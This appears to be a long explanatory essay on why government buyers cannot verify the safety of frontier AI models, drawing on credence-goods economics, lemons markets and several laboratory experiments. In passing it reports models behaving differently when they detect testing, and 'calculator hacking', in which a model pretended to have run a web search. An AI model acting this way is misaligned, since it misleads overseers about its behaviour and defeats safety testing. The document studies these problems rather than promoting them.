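# Buying AI safety that the government cannot check: information asymmetry and credence goods in defense procurement

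## Why a government buyer cannot check the safety of an AI model

Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. It is common in defense procurement because the firm that builds a system nearly always understands it better than the officials who buy it. The gap is wider for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The vendor trained the model, tested it and decided what to fix before release, but the buyer gets access only to the finished product and some documents about it. Even after years of use, the buyer may know no more about how safe the model is than at the time of purchase. Economists call such a product a credence good.

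Suppose a defense office wants a model to summarize intelligence reports and draft supply plans, and two vendors bid. Their models score about the same on public benchmarks, and neither makes a serious error in the office's own trial of 1,000 prompts. Vendor A spent months looking for rare failures, such as a summary that cites an invented source, and training its model to avoid them. Vendor B skipped most of that work and charges less. If A's model fails badly once in 10 million conversations and B's once in 100,000 (the figures are made up), B's model has about a 1% chance of failing badly at least once in 1,000 prompts. In about 99 out of 100 such trials, the office would see no serious errors from either model and a lower price from B.

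### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Clothes are a search good because a shopper can inspect them before paying, while wine is an experience good because the buyer has to taste it to judge it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example.

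*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists have used the term "credence good" for two different situations. In the classical one, the buyer does not know what she needs. A driver can tell whether her car runs after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part. In the other, the buyer knows what she wants but never learns whether she got it. Someone who buys tuna, for example, cannot tell from the fish whether the crew avoided killing dolphins. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) calls products like the tuna "label credence goods".

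A defense office buying an AI model does not know how much safety work its use requires, and it cannot tell afterwards whether the vendor did that work. A driver taking a car to a mechanic also doesn't know how much work is needed, but can tell that a repair was bad when the car breaks down again. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) bases its formal model of expert sellers on the assumption that customers can see whether the original fault persists. The defense office may not get such a signal, because an AI model with too little safety work may run well for a year.

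### Principals and agents

A principal is a party that wants something done, and an agent is the party that does it, with knowledge or effort the principal cannot see. Here the office is the principal and the vendor is its agent, and two things can go wrong between them.

Adverse selection occurs before the parties sign a contract. If the office cannot tell A from B, it will not pay A's higher price, so A either drops the extra safety work or stops bidding. George Akerlof described the same mechanism in the used-car market in 1970. Moral hazard arises after signing, when a party takes less care because nobody sees its effort and others bear the loss. A vendor that promised to retest every update before shipping it might skip the tests in a busy month. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes the buyer's corresponding tasks as a "selection problem" of finding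 good suppliers and a "monitoring problem" of seeing whether they keep to what they agreed.

Both failures can occur even when the vendor is honest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at the AI company OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that firms will under-invest in safety wherever customers cannot get information about it, and that racing against competitors makes this worse. They assumed only as a worst case that companies seek nothing but profit, and said they did not find that assumption plausible. Well-meaning firms face the same pressure, because safety work takes time and money and customers do not reward work they cannot see.

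### Why safety stays out of sight

The office can test a model as much as it likes, but serious failures are rare enough that tests can miss them. If a model fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about one chance in ten of catching it, and a tester needs about 30 million for a 95% chance. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

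Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, also offer the best hope of estimating the risk of failures too rare to appear in testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth, so they measure each query's probability of producing the bad behavior, even when no single answer shows it. The highest of these probabilities rise regularly as the number of queries grows. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest (on a transformed scale) and extend it to volumes they never tested. When they used only 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But most of these experiments read the model's output probabilities directly, which a customer often cannot do, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use.

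Safety tests often do not show how a model will behave after release. People write test prompts by hand or pick them because they provoke failures, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from tests with what happened after release. OpenAI's existing test, built from real prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, covered only the production of forbidden content. When the rate of such content later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the test had correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

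Their own method did far better on the same categories, at 92%. It takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehavior. But those conversations come from OpenAI's private logs. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error in predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the public data, the method correctly identified the better-behaved of two OpenAI models about 64% of the time. That would help an outsider choose between two bids, but the result would be far from certain. Both datasets also come from ordinary chat. The researchers left out business customers' traffic, and no public dataset closely resembles the work of a military headquarters.

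A defense office that already runs a model could replay its recorded conversations on the candidate models and count the errors. This should work well for common errors, but it will not find the one-in-10-million failure, and an office buying its first model has no records to replay.

If the office buys B's model and uses it for 10 million conversations a year, it should expect about a hundred serious failures a year, where A's model would have produced one. But users may not notice them. OpenAI tracked one misbehavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A user who got a correct sum had no reason to complain. OpenAI's researchers counted such cases with an automated grader that reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see in raw form.

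Harm is harder to trace back to an AI model in military work because more steps separate the two. Suppose a model leaves a detail out of a summary, an analyst passes the summary on, and a commander acts on it, leading to a strike on the wrong building. Poor intelligence, haste or a badly worded prompt could also have caused the mistake. Human review doesn't reliably catch such errors, and the reviewer's own judgment becomes another possible cause. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) notes that people tend to over-rely on algorithmic recommendations. Even where waiting would eventually teach the buyer something, Askell and colleagues warn that it leaves both the buyer and the public exposed in the meantime, and some failures are irreversible.

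The government's remaining option is to ask the vendor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers each year on what they disclose, found them most opaque about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Companies tend to publish safety test results, but they give less detail on how they ran the tests and on whether the test questions also appeared in the training data, which would inflate the scores. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses scored above average, so a large customer's questions may have some effect.

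A government buyer has to be able to judge a vendor's answers. Zick and colleagues studied two checklists that governments use when buying AI, and spoke with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They worried that, without an AI expert in the room, an assessment depends on whether the vendor's answer is plausible rather than whether it is satisfactory. For example, a vendor can report equal accuracy for every group of people, and a procurement officer may accept this as proof that the system is unbiased. An expert would ask whether the errors in each group are mostly false positives or false negatives.

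The vendor does not know everything either. Williams and colleagues would have forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations before GPT-5.4's release; the actual rate was 35.2. But the information asymmetry seems to remain, because the vendor has the logs, the training records and the model's reasoning. The vendor also decides how hard to look for problems, so it can truthfully tell the buyer that it found none even if it never looked.

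### Credence and Potemkin attributes

Some of these facts about a model are harder to check than others. German economists use the term "Potemkin attribute", after the sham villages of legend, for a quality that nobody can check by examining the finished product. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003), in *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen*, a paper on the credibility of food certification, distinguish it from a credence attribute such as purity, which a laboratory can test even though the shopper cannot. How the farmer treated the animal is a Potemkin attribute, because no laboratory can determine it from the meat.

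A buyer has more reason to trust a seller's claims when an outside body might expose false ones, because a seller that has spent heavily on its reputation then has something to lose by lying. No outside body can expose a false claim about a Potemkin attribute, so the seller risks almost nothing by claiming quality.

Cihon and colleagues applied the distinction to AI. They class safety against rare or diverse threats as a credence attribute, because an organized third party could collect enough observations to judge it. They class the extent of the developer's testing as a Potemkin attribute, because only insiders can see it. They list security as both, which seems right, because an outside team can attack a finished model and find vulnerabilities but cannot see which employees were able to tamper with the training.

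For the office with two bids, the facts it cares about sort roughly as follows.

| What the office wants to know | When it can find out | Kind of attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Price, speed, license terms, published test scores | Before signing | Search |
| Common errors, refusals of legitimate tasks, outages | Within weeks of use | Experience |
| Rate of rare serious failures, resistance to new kinds of attack | Through very large tests by specialists, if at all | Credence |
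| Training data, how hard the vendor looked for failures, what it found and left alone | Only from inside the company | Potemkin |

A buyer can therefore observe a fair amount of what people loosely call safety. If a model regularly gets dates wrong or refuses to discuss explosives with a demolition unit, the office will know within the month. That knowledge also becomes outdated. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median type of misbehavior, the rate varied more during a single model's service life than between one model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions after release.

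### Who wants what

The program office, which has so far stood in for "the government" here, has different incentives from the public and the Department of Defense. The public pays for the model and wants a defense that works and does not harm the wrong people. The department acts for the public, but it also wants new capability quickly, across hundreds of programs, before rivals get it. It assigns each purchase to a program office, the team that runs a single acquisition. Superiors judge that team largely on cost, schedule and performance, and if a failure surfaces five years later, different people will probably be running the office. The vendor wants revenue, a good reputation and a release before its competitors.

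At every link in this chain, a principal cannot fully see how careful its agent is. The department can check that a program office delivered a model on time, but it will struggle to check whether the office pressed the vendor on safety. Better information for the program office would solve only part of the problem, because an office that could tell A from B might still take the cheaper bid. Some of the people at risk are also outside the chain. Askell and colleagues expected much of the harm from AI to fall on third parties, who in war include civilians.

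### How the military buys a model

The US military has three main ways to get a frontier model, and each gives it a different amount of leverage over what it cannot check.

The government usually buys through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases, which the Defense Department supplements with its own rules. These contracts include standard clauses on matters such as inspection, changes and termination. For commercial products, though, agencies have long relied on the seller's quality controls instead of government inspection before delivery, unless inspection is customary in the trade. They also generally accept the seller's standard license for commercial software, to the extent that it fits federal law and their needs. This is sensible for office chairs, because thousands of other customers have already found out whether the chairs break,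 but those customers' experience does not reveal a credence attribute such as the safety of an AI model.

The department can also sign an other transaction agreement, a contract exempt from most of the standard rules. Congress allowed these agreements for research and prototypes, partly to attract technology firms unwilling to do the usual paperwork, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition. The parties negotiate nearly all the terms, so an office could demand test logs, notice of every update, or a right to send in its own examiners. It could also end up with fewer protections than the standard clauses provide if it doesn't think to ask for them or wants the model badly enough to give them up.

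The model may also arrive inside another product, such as a cloud service or an intelligence-analysis package. The department then contracts with the reseller, and the developer's promises about the model are to the reseller too. This adds another agent to the chain, which may know little more about the model's training than the department does. The office may not even realize that it is buying AI. An official told Zick and colleagues about a case-management system that a government had bought to help welfare caseworkers. An AI component decided the order in which the caseworkers saw claims. Nobody had planned for AI when the purchase began, so the special checks for AI never applied.

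## How liability and checking change what expert sellers do: the 2011 laboratory experiment

A defense office that cannot see how much safety work a vendor did can still try to reduce what the vendor gains by skimping. It can hold the vendor responsible if the product turns out not to be good enough, or it can check that the vendor supplied what it billed for. Economists call the first liability and the second verifiability. In theory, either one is enough to keep a seller honest. In the 2011 experiment, in which 936 students played for money, liability worked but verifiability on its own had almost no effect.

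### A buyer with an unknown problem

The theory comes from Dulleck and Kerschbamer, who built a simple model in 2006 to explain why earlier research on credence goods had reached contradictory results. A buyer has either a minor problem or a major one. She knows how common each is, but not which one she has. The seller posts prices for two treatments, a cheap one that fixes only a minor problem and an expensive one that fixes either. The seller then examines the buyer, learns which problem she has and supplies one of the treatments. A buyer who comes in must accept the seller's choice and pay for it.

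The seller can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment is supplying the cheap treatment for a major problem.
- Overtreatment is supplying the expensive treatment for a minor problem.
- Overcharging is supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

Only an undertreated buyer finds out that something went wrong. Overcharging itself wastes nothing because it only moves money from buyer to seller, but fear of it can stop people from buying.

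In this model, liability means the seller cannot give the cheap treatment to a buyer with a major problem. Verifiability means the seller cannot bill for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one. Drivers get some verifiability when they ask a mechanic to put the old parts in the trunk. The parts show that the mechanic replaced something, though most drivers could not tell whether it needed replacing.

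### What a selfish seller does under each rule

In the experiment, a fixed problem is worth 10 points to the buyer, and an unfixed one is worth nothing. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Half of all buyers have a major problem. Prices are whole numbers, and a buyer or seller who does not trade gets 1.6 points. A seller who always supplies the right treatment spends 4 points on average, so an honest trade creates an average of 6 points for the two to divide.

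Without either rule, the seller earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. The buyer expects this, so she counts on only a 50% chance that her problem will be fixed, which is worth 5 points to her on average. She will pay at most 3, because at a higher price she would do better by staying out. At a price of 3, the seller earns only 1 point, less than the 1.6 from staying out, so nobody trades. If fixing the problem were worth much more to the buyer, they would trade, but every buyer would still get the cheap treatment.

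With liability alone, the seller has to fix the problem. Overtreatment would cost the seller 4 points more and bring in no extra revenue, so the seller supplies the right treatment and bills everyone the higher price. Buyers also expect this, but they are now sure of getting 10 points of value and will pay up to 8. The seller earns 4 on average and the buyer 2. Buyers with minor problems are nominally overcharged, but in effect the seller is charging one flat price that both sides understand.

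With verifiability alone, the bill has to match the treatment, so the seller compares mark-ups, meaning price minus cost. If the cheap treatment has the larger mark-up, everyone gets the cheap one. If the expensive treatment has the larger mark-up, everyone gets that. The seller has no reason to prefer the wrong treatment only when the two mark-ups are equal:

*p*(expensive) − *c*(expensive) = *p*(cheap) − *c*(cheap)

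With costs of 2 and 6, the two prices must differ by exactly 4.

A selfish seller would choose such prices because buyers can work out the seller's incentives from the price list. At prices of 6 and 10, both mark-ups are 4. The buyer trusts the diagnosis, pays 8 on average and keeps 2, and the seller earns 4. If the cheap treatment had the higher mark-up, the buyer would pay no more than 3 for it and the seller would earn 1. If the expensive treatment had the higher mark-up, the buyer would pay no more than 8 and the seller would earn 2. Equal mark-ups are therefore the most profitable. This argument also assumes that a seller who earns the same either way will choose the right treatment.

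In the experiment, the most common prices were 6 and 8. If the seller is honest, these prices split the gains evenly between buyer and seller, at 3 points each. The next table shows what a purely selfish seller would do at those prices.

| Rule | Selfish seller's best choice at prices of 6 and 8 | Seller's average profit | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Cheap treatment for all, bill 8 | 6 | −3 |
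| Verifiability only | Cheap treatment for all, bill 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Liability only | Right treatment, bill 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | Right treatment, matching bill | 3 | 3 |

### The experiment

Dulleck and colleagues put students into groups of eight, with four buyers and four sellers who kept their roles for 16 rounds. Every 4 points were worth one euro, and participants earned about 14 euros on average. The researchers ran 16 versions of the market, covering every combination of four features: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In versions with reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. In versions with competition, they could choose among four sellers' prices instead of facing one assigned seller. After each round, buyers saw their own earnings, from which they could tell whether the seller had fixed their problem.

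The results without reputation or competition were as follows.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who trade, predicted | None | All | All | All |
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overtreatment of minor problems | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging for minor problems | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
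| Share of possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyer's average earnings per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability raised trade and earnings much as the theory predicted. The market with verifiability alone did no better than the one with no rules. In both markets, buyers averaged about 1 point a round, so they would have earned more by refusing to trade. They were slow to learn this, partly because a buyer with a minor problem cannot be undertreated. Buyers traded again 57% of the time after the seller fixed their problem, compared with 32% after being undertreated.

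The market with neither rule survived because some sellers were honest anyway. In that version, 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Overcharging remained common under liability, but it cost buyers little because most sellers set their two prices close together. The average price was higher with liability alone (7.77) than with neither rule (7.08), but buyers with liability still kept about twice as much.

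### Why verifiability failed

The theory predicted that sellers would post equal mark-ups, but in the markets with verifiability only about 4% of price lists had them. About 95% gave the cheap treatment the larger mark-up, which rewards undertreatment.

With verifiability alone, sellers who posted equal mark-ups still overtreated 40% of buyers with minor problems. The most common such prices were 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earn the seller 2 points either way. A buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 points if she gets the cheap treatment but only 2 if the seller overtreats her. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore make their earnings equal by overtreating her, without losing any points.

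Dulleck and colleagues think that such preferences explain most of the failure. When mark-ups are equal, the seller earns the same whether he helps or hurts the buyer, so the outcome depends on his goodwill. Under liability it does not, because undertreatment is impossible and overtreatment costs him 4 points. A follow-up experiment by Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck supports this explanation. According to the review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, fewer than a quarter of the sellers in that experiment behaved as the standard theory of self-interest assumes.

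The review also covers a 2016 model by Hilger in which buyers do not know the sellers' costs, so they cannot tell whether the mark-ups are equal. Sellers in the model are then no longer fully honest. Unknown costs cannot explain the 2011 result, because the researchers had read the costs aloud to everyone. They would be a serious problem for a defense office, which rarely knows what another month of safety testing costs an AI company.

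### Reputation and competition

Reputation helped sellers more than buyers. In the market with no rules, it raised trade from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated 56% of major problems, about the same as without reputation. Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but buyers still averaged only 0.75 points a round. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to recognize a seller may have made buyers too trusting.

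Competition cut prices by about 2 points and brought in more buyers, but it did not make sellers more careful. With no rules, undertreatment was 73% with competition and 53% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When competition was combined with liability, nearly all buyers traded, and their average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56. Sellers averaged 1.23, less than they would have earned by staying out, so in a real market some of them would probably have left.

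Verifiability worked better when combined with reputation and competition. Undertreatment then fell to 36%, and the market achieved 46% of the possible gains, compared with 16% under verifiability alone and 84% under liability alone. So checking has some value if buyers can remember how a seller treated them and go elsewhere.

### What later studies found

Later research has not strengthened the case for reputation much. Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found that reputation brought large benefits in laboratory markets for experience goods, but Dulleck and colleagues point out that buyers in those markets always detected cheating, which makes a good reputation more valuable. In a field study of car repair, Henry Schneider took a car to garages undercover, sometimes saying that he was new in town and looking for a regular mechanic and sometimes that he was about to leave. Garages charged about 37%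 less for the diagnosis when repeat business was possible, but Schneider found no evidence that their repairs were more honest.

The evidence on competition is mixed. Undercover visits by the German automobile club found less fraud where garages had more rivals nearby. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The number of competitors nearby made no difference to whether a dentist did so. A laboratory study by Mimra and colleagues found more undertreatment and overcharging when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Low prices leave a seller with less to lose from a bad reputation, so a defense office has reason to be wary of awarding safety-critical work to the lowest bidder.

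In two laboratory experiments, second opinions led to more correct treatment or less overtreatment, at least when they were cheap to get. They made little difference in the Swiss study, where 29% of dentists recommended unnecessary work to the ordinary patient and 27% did so when he said other dentists were reviewing his X-ray online. Some models predict that second opinions can backfire, because sellers give vaguer or false diagnoses to stop customers from taking the advice elsewhere. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call the overall effect ambiguous.

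The finding that liability improves these markets has held up best in later research. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that liability helps under a wider range of assumptions than verifiability does. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulations in which language models played buyers and sellers. With liability, every buyer chose to trade, and the sellers overcharged unless their instructions made them averse to inequality. The students in the 2011 experiment behaved in much the same way.

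### What a major problem means in a military purchase

In a military purchase, the buyer's "problem" is how much safety work the intended use requires. Take the office that wants a model to draft supply plans and summarize intelligence reports. If a logistics officer checks every plan, the vendor's ordinary safety work may be enough, and the problem is minor. If commanders will use the summaries to choose targets, and an enemy may plant documents to mislead the model, the problem is major. The expensive treatment is then months of searching for rare failures and training the model to avoid them. The vendor has seen how its models fail, so it often knows better than the office which problem the office has.

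Undertreatment would be selling a model that has had only ordinary safety work for a use that needs more. Overtreatment would be selling months of adversarial testing for a tool that fills in travel forms. Overcharging would be billing for a long test campaign but stopping it halfway.

Verifiability would let the office confirm that the vendor ran the tests it charged for, but the experiment gives a reason not to rely on this alone. A vendor could tell the office that its standard safety package is sufficient, run every test in it and bill accurately, and the model could still be unfit for choosing targets. An auditor comparing the invoice with the test logs would not detect the problem.

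Equal mark-ups would help in principle, because the vendor would earn the same profit on the standard version as on the one with extra safety work and would have no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. But the office would need to know the vendor's costs to set or recognize such prices. Under a flat license fee, every dollar the vendor does not spend on safety is profit. The model also predicts a flat fee under liability, but there the fee does no harm because the vendor bears the cost of failure and has to solve the problem anyway.

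The comparison is weakest on costs. A mechanic pays for each repair separately, while an AI company does much of its safety work once and spreads the cost over all its customers. A large customer that insists on better safety may therefore get it for the others too, and a small one may have little influence over the vendor.

### Where a defense office is worse off than the buyer in the model

Undertreated buyers in the experiment knew it at the end of the round, but a defense office may never find out. If it never does, the product is more like the dolphin-safe tuna. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that research on such goods does not discuss liability as a remedy, because there is no observable success or failure. The research covers third-party certification, minimum standards set by governments, and disclosure of facts that someone can check. Military AI seems to fall between the two kinds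 of good, since liability could work only for the failures that come to light.

The students' other large advantage was that liability always worked, because the software removed the option of undertreating. Outside the laboratory, a seller is held liable only after a failure, and only if the buyer notices it, can prove the cause, and has a contract or a court that will make the seller pay. Suppose a seller in the experiment charges 8 points and has to refund them if caught undertreating. Undertreating saves 4 points, so it is profitable whenever the chance of having to refund is below 50%. For a rare failure in a military headquarters, the chance could easily be lower.

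Dulleck and Kerschbamer described several of these difficulties in 2006. A bad car repair may hold for a while, so liability has to last until it fails. But over a longer period the car may break down for other reasons, and an owner who expects full compensation has less reason to take care of it. An AI vendor could blame a failure on a badly worded prompt, an enemy attack or a use it had warned against. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention that American health maintenance organizations, which provide care for a fixed fee, sought government intervention to relieve them of liability and sometimes got it.

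The 2011 experiment therefore compared perfect liability with perfect verifiability, while a defense office has to choose between flawed versions of both. The result is good evidence that accurate bills do not stop undertreatment. It is weaker evidence that a liability clause in a real contract would stop it, and such a clause might change very little if the vendor expects never to pay under it.

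The sellers in the model also diagnose every problem correctly and at no cost. *The Role of Diagnostic Ability in Markets for Expert Services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2020) studies sellers who sometimes misdiagnose. When buyers cannot tell good diagnosticians from bad ones, both earn the same, so neither has a reason to invest in getting better. An AI company has the same weak incentive to spend money on learning which military uses are dangerous. Liu and colleagues find that warranties or fines are effective when someone can verify whether the treatment succeeded, which again depends on failures being discovered.

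In their model, ignoring an unreliable diagnosis can also be the best policy. With the experiment's costs and values, giving everyone the expensive treatment creates 4 points per trade. Following a diagnosis creates more only if the diagnosis is right over 60% of the time. If neither the vendor nor the office can tell with much confidence which uses need extra safety work, doing that work for all of them may be cheaper in the long run.

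Finally, the students spent their own money and bore their own losses, which could not exceed the price they had paid. Losses from a military AI failure can far exceed the value of the contract. The program office also spends public money, and sellers seem to behave differently when buyers aren't spending their own. In a field experiment in Athens, taxi drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer would reimburse the fare, compared with 20% of the others.

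## When careful vendors leave the market: a 2026 experiment on AI buyers

All the sellers in the 2011 experiment had the same costs, but AI vendors that do more safety work have higher costs to recover. This can lead to adverse selection, in which careful vendors leave the market because buyers will not pay them more.

### Akerlof's lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained this with used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and then the price does too.

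Suppose, using made-up figures, that a safe AI model is worth 100 to a defense office and costs the vendor 80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. If the office could tell them apart, it could buy a safe model for between 80 and 100, and the two sides would share a gain of 20. If half the models on offer are safe and the office cannot tell which, it will pay at most 70, the average value of a model. The safe vendor cannot cover its costs at that price and withdraws. Once the office realizes that only unsafe models are left, it will pay at most 40, and the shared gain falls to 10.

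If a share *g* of the models is safe, the office will pay up to

100*g* + 40(1 − *g*) = 40 + 60*g*

This reaches 80, the safe vendor's cost, when two-thirds of the models are safe.

| Share of safe models at the start | Most the office will pay for an unknown model | Safe vendor | Unsafe vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94 | Earns up to 14 | Earns up to 64 |
| 70% | 82 | Earns up to 2 | Earns up to 52 |
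| 50% | 70 | Withdraws | Earns up to 10, at a price of 40 |
| 30% | 58 | Withdraws | Earns up to 10, at a price of 40 |

Even when 90% of the models are safe, an unsafe vendor earns 50 more per sale than a safe one. A vendor that can choose how much safety work to do therefore has a reason to do less, and the share of safe models may soon fall. Akerlof noted that the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, because one more good product only slightly raises the average quality buyers use to judge products.

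With many grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car for sale then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

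Akerlof listed several institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. Suppose every vendor has to pay the office 60 if its model is found to be unsafe. If the office detected every unsafe model, supplying one would cost 90 in total, and the safe vendor would have the advantage. But supplying a safe model is more profitable only if the office detects more than five in six unsafe models. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), some AI companies have gone further and offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales.

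### How buyers behaved in the experiment

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose among AI systems when some are lemons. They recruited 330 participants online and gave each 30 yes-or-no decisions: whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about £0.10.

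Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% right on their own, which is worth 16.5 coins per decision. Participants who delegated gave up this amount, so the researchers treated it as the price of using an AI system. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct. A new set of ten systems then replaced the old one, so nobody could stick with a system that had worked.

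The researchers varied the number of lemons (three, six or nine out of ten) and what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy score. All the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the lemons, whose poor training data made them unreliable on new cases.
- With full disclosure, they saw the quality of the training data too, which was enough to identify a good system. The researchers tried this only with nine lemons.

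Thirty people had full disclosure, and each of the other six combinations had 50 participants.

How much a high score should reassure a buyer depends on how common lemons are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer. If *g* is the share of good systems and *b* is the chance that a lemon scores high, then

Pr(good | high score) = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

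A system with a low score is always a lemon. The probability that a system with a high score is good is the number of good systems with high scores divided by the number of all systems with high scores. When six of the ten systems are lemons, four good systems and two lemons score high, so the probability is 67%. It is 88% with three lemons and 25% with nine.

The next table gives the average gain or loss, in coins per decision, for a participant of average ability who delegates and uses the scores correctly. The figures follow from the accuracies and payments above. Some differ slightly from the paper's, but the signs are the same.

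| Lemons out of ten | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.8 | +7.7 | Not tested |
| 6 | −3.0 | +3.0 | Not tested |
| 9 | −9.8 | −6.4 | +10.5 |

Without full disclosure, such a participant should delegate every decision when there are three lemons and none when there are nine. Participants did delegate less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted much too little. With no or partial disclosure, they delegated 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine.

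Partial disclosure did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. It cut the odds of picking a lemon by about 91% with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. Earnings per ten decisions rose by 36 coins with three lemons, 24 with six and 8 with nine, though the last increase could be due to chance. The disclosed scores offset almost all the harm from raising the number of lemons from three to six.

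Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, or about three more correct answers. Participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned an average of 147 coins less than the 810 they could have expected from always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI.

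The experiment tests Akerlof's assumption that buyers know how common lemons are, which determines what they pay in his model. It does not test whether careful vendors leave, because prices were fixed and no seller could withdraw. The participants who had to learn the share of lemons from experience overestimated it when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and their guesses hardly improved. In a real market, both errors would hurt careful vendors, because buyers would pay them too little when most vendors are careful and would keep careless vendors in business when most are careless.

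A defense office would probably find it harder to learn than these participants did. They found out at once whether each answer was right, and their lemons did worse than a coin toss, while an unsafe frontier model may work well nearly all the time. But the participants were members of the public playing for a few pounds, and a defense office can take months over a purchase and hire specialists.

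Bayes' rule also shows how good a safety test must be to keep careful vendors in the market. In the earlier example, half the models are safe. If every safe model passes the test and a third of the unsafe ones do, a model that passes has a 75% chance of being safe. The office will pay up to 85 for it, so the safe vendor can sell. The test is good enough as long as no more than half of the unsafe models pass. In the office's trial of 1,000 prompts, about 99% of models like vendor B's would pass, so the office would still pay little more than 70.

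### When companies choose their own quality

Akerlof's example starts with a given mix of good and bad products, but AI companies decide how reliable to make their models. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a theoretical preprint, models that decision. Two companies compete for users, who differ in which product they find more convenient. Each company first chooses to build either a standard model or a more reliable one, which costs more to develop and run and responds more slowly. A company with a reliable model can then pay for certification, such as an outside audit, which is always accurate. Finally, both companies set prices.

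Only some users understand the certificate. The others choose by price, speed and convenience, though they benefit from the reliability if they end up with the better model. If *u* is the share of users who understand, *v* the value of the extra reliability and *ℓ* the cost of slower answers, the average user sees the reliable model's advantage as

*uv* − *ℓ*

Suppose the reliability is worth 10 to each user, the slowness takes away 1, and the reliable model costs 2 more per user to run. Suppose also that 30% of users understand the certificate and that more spending on it would not raise this share. The average user then sees an advantage of 2, which just covers the extra running cost. A company that built the reliable model would get half the market and the same profit per user as its rival, so it could not recover any of its development cost, and neither company builds it. If one had,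 each of its users would have been better off by 7 after all running costs. That is 3.5 per user averaged over the whole market, so the model would have been worth developing at any cost below 3.5 per user.

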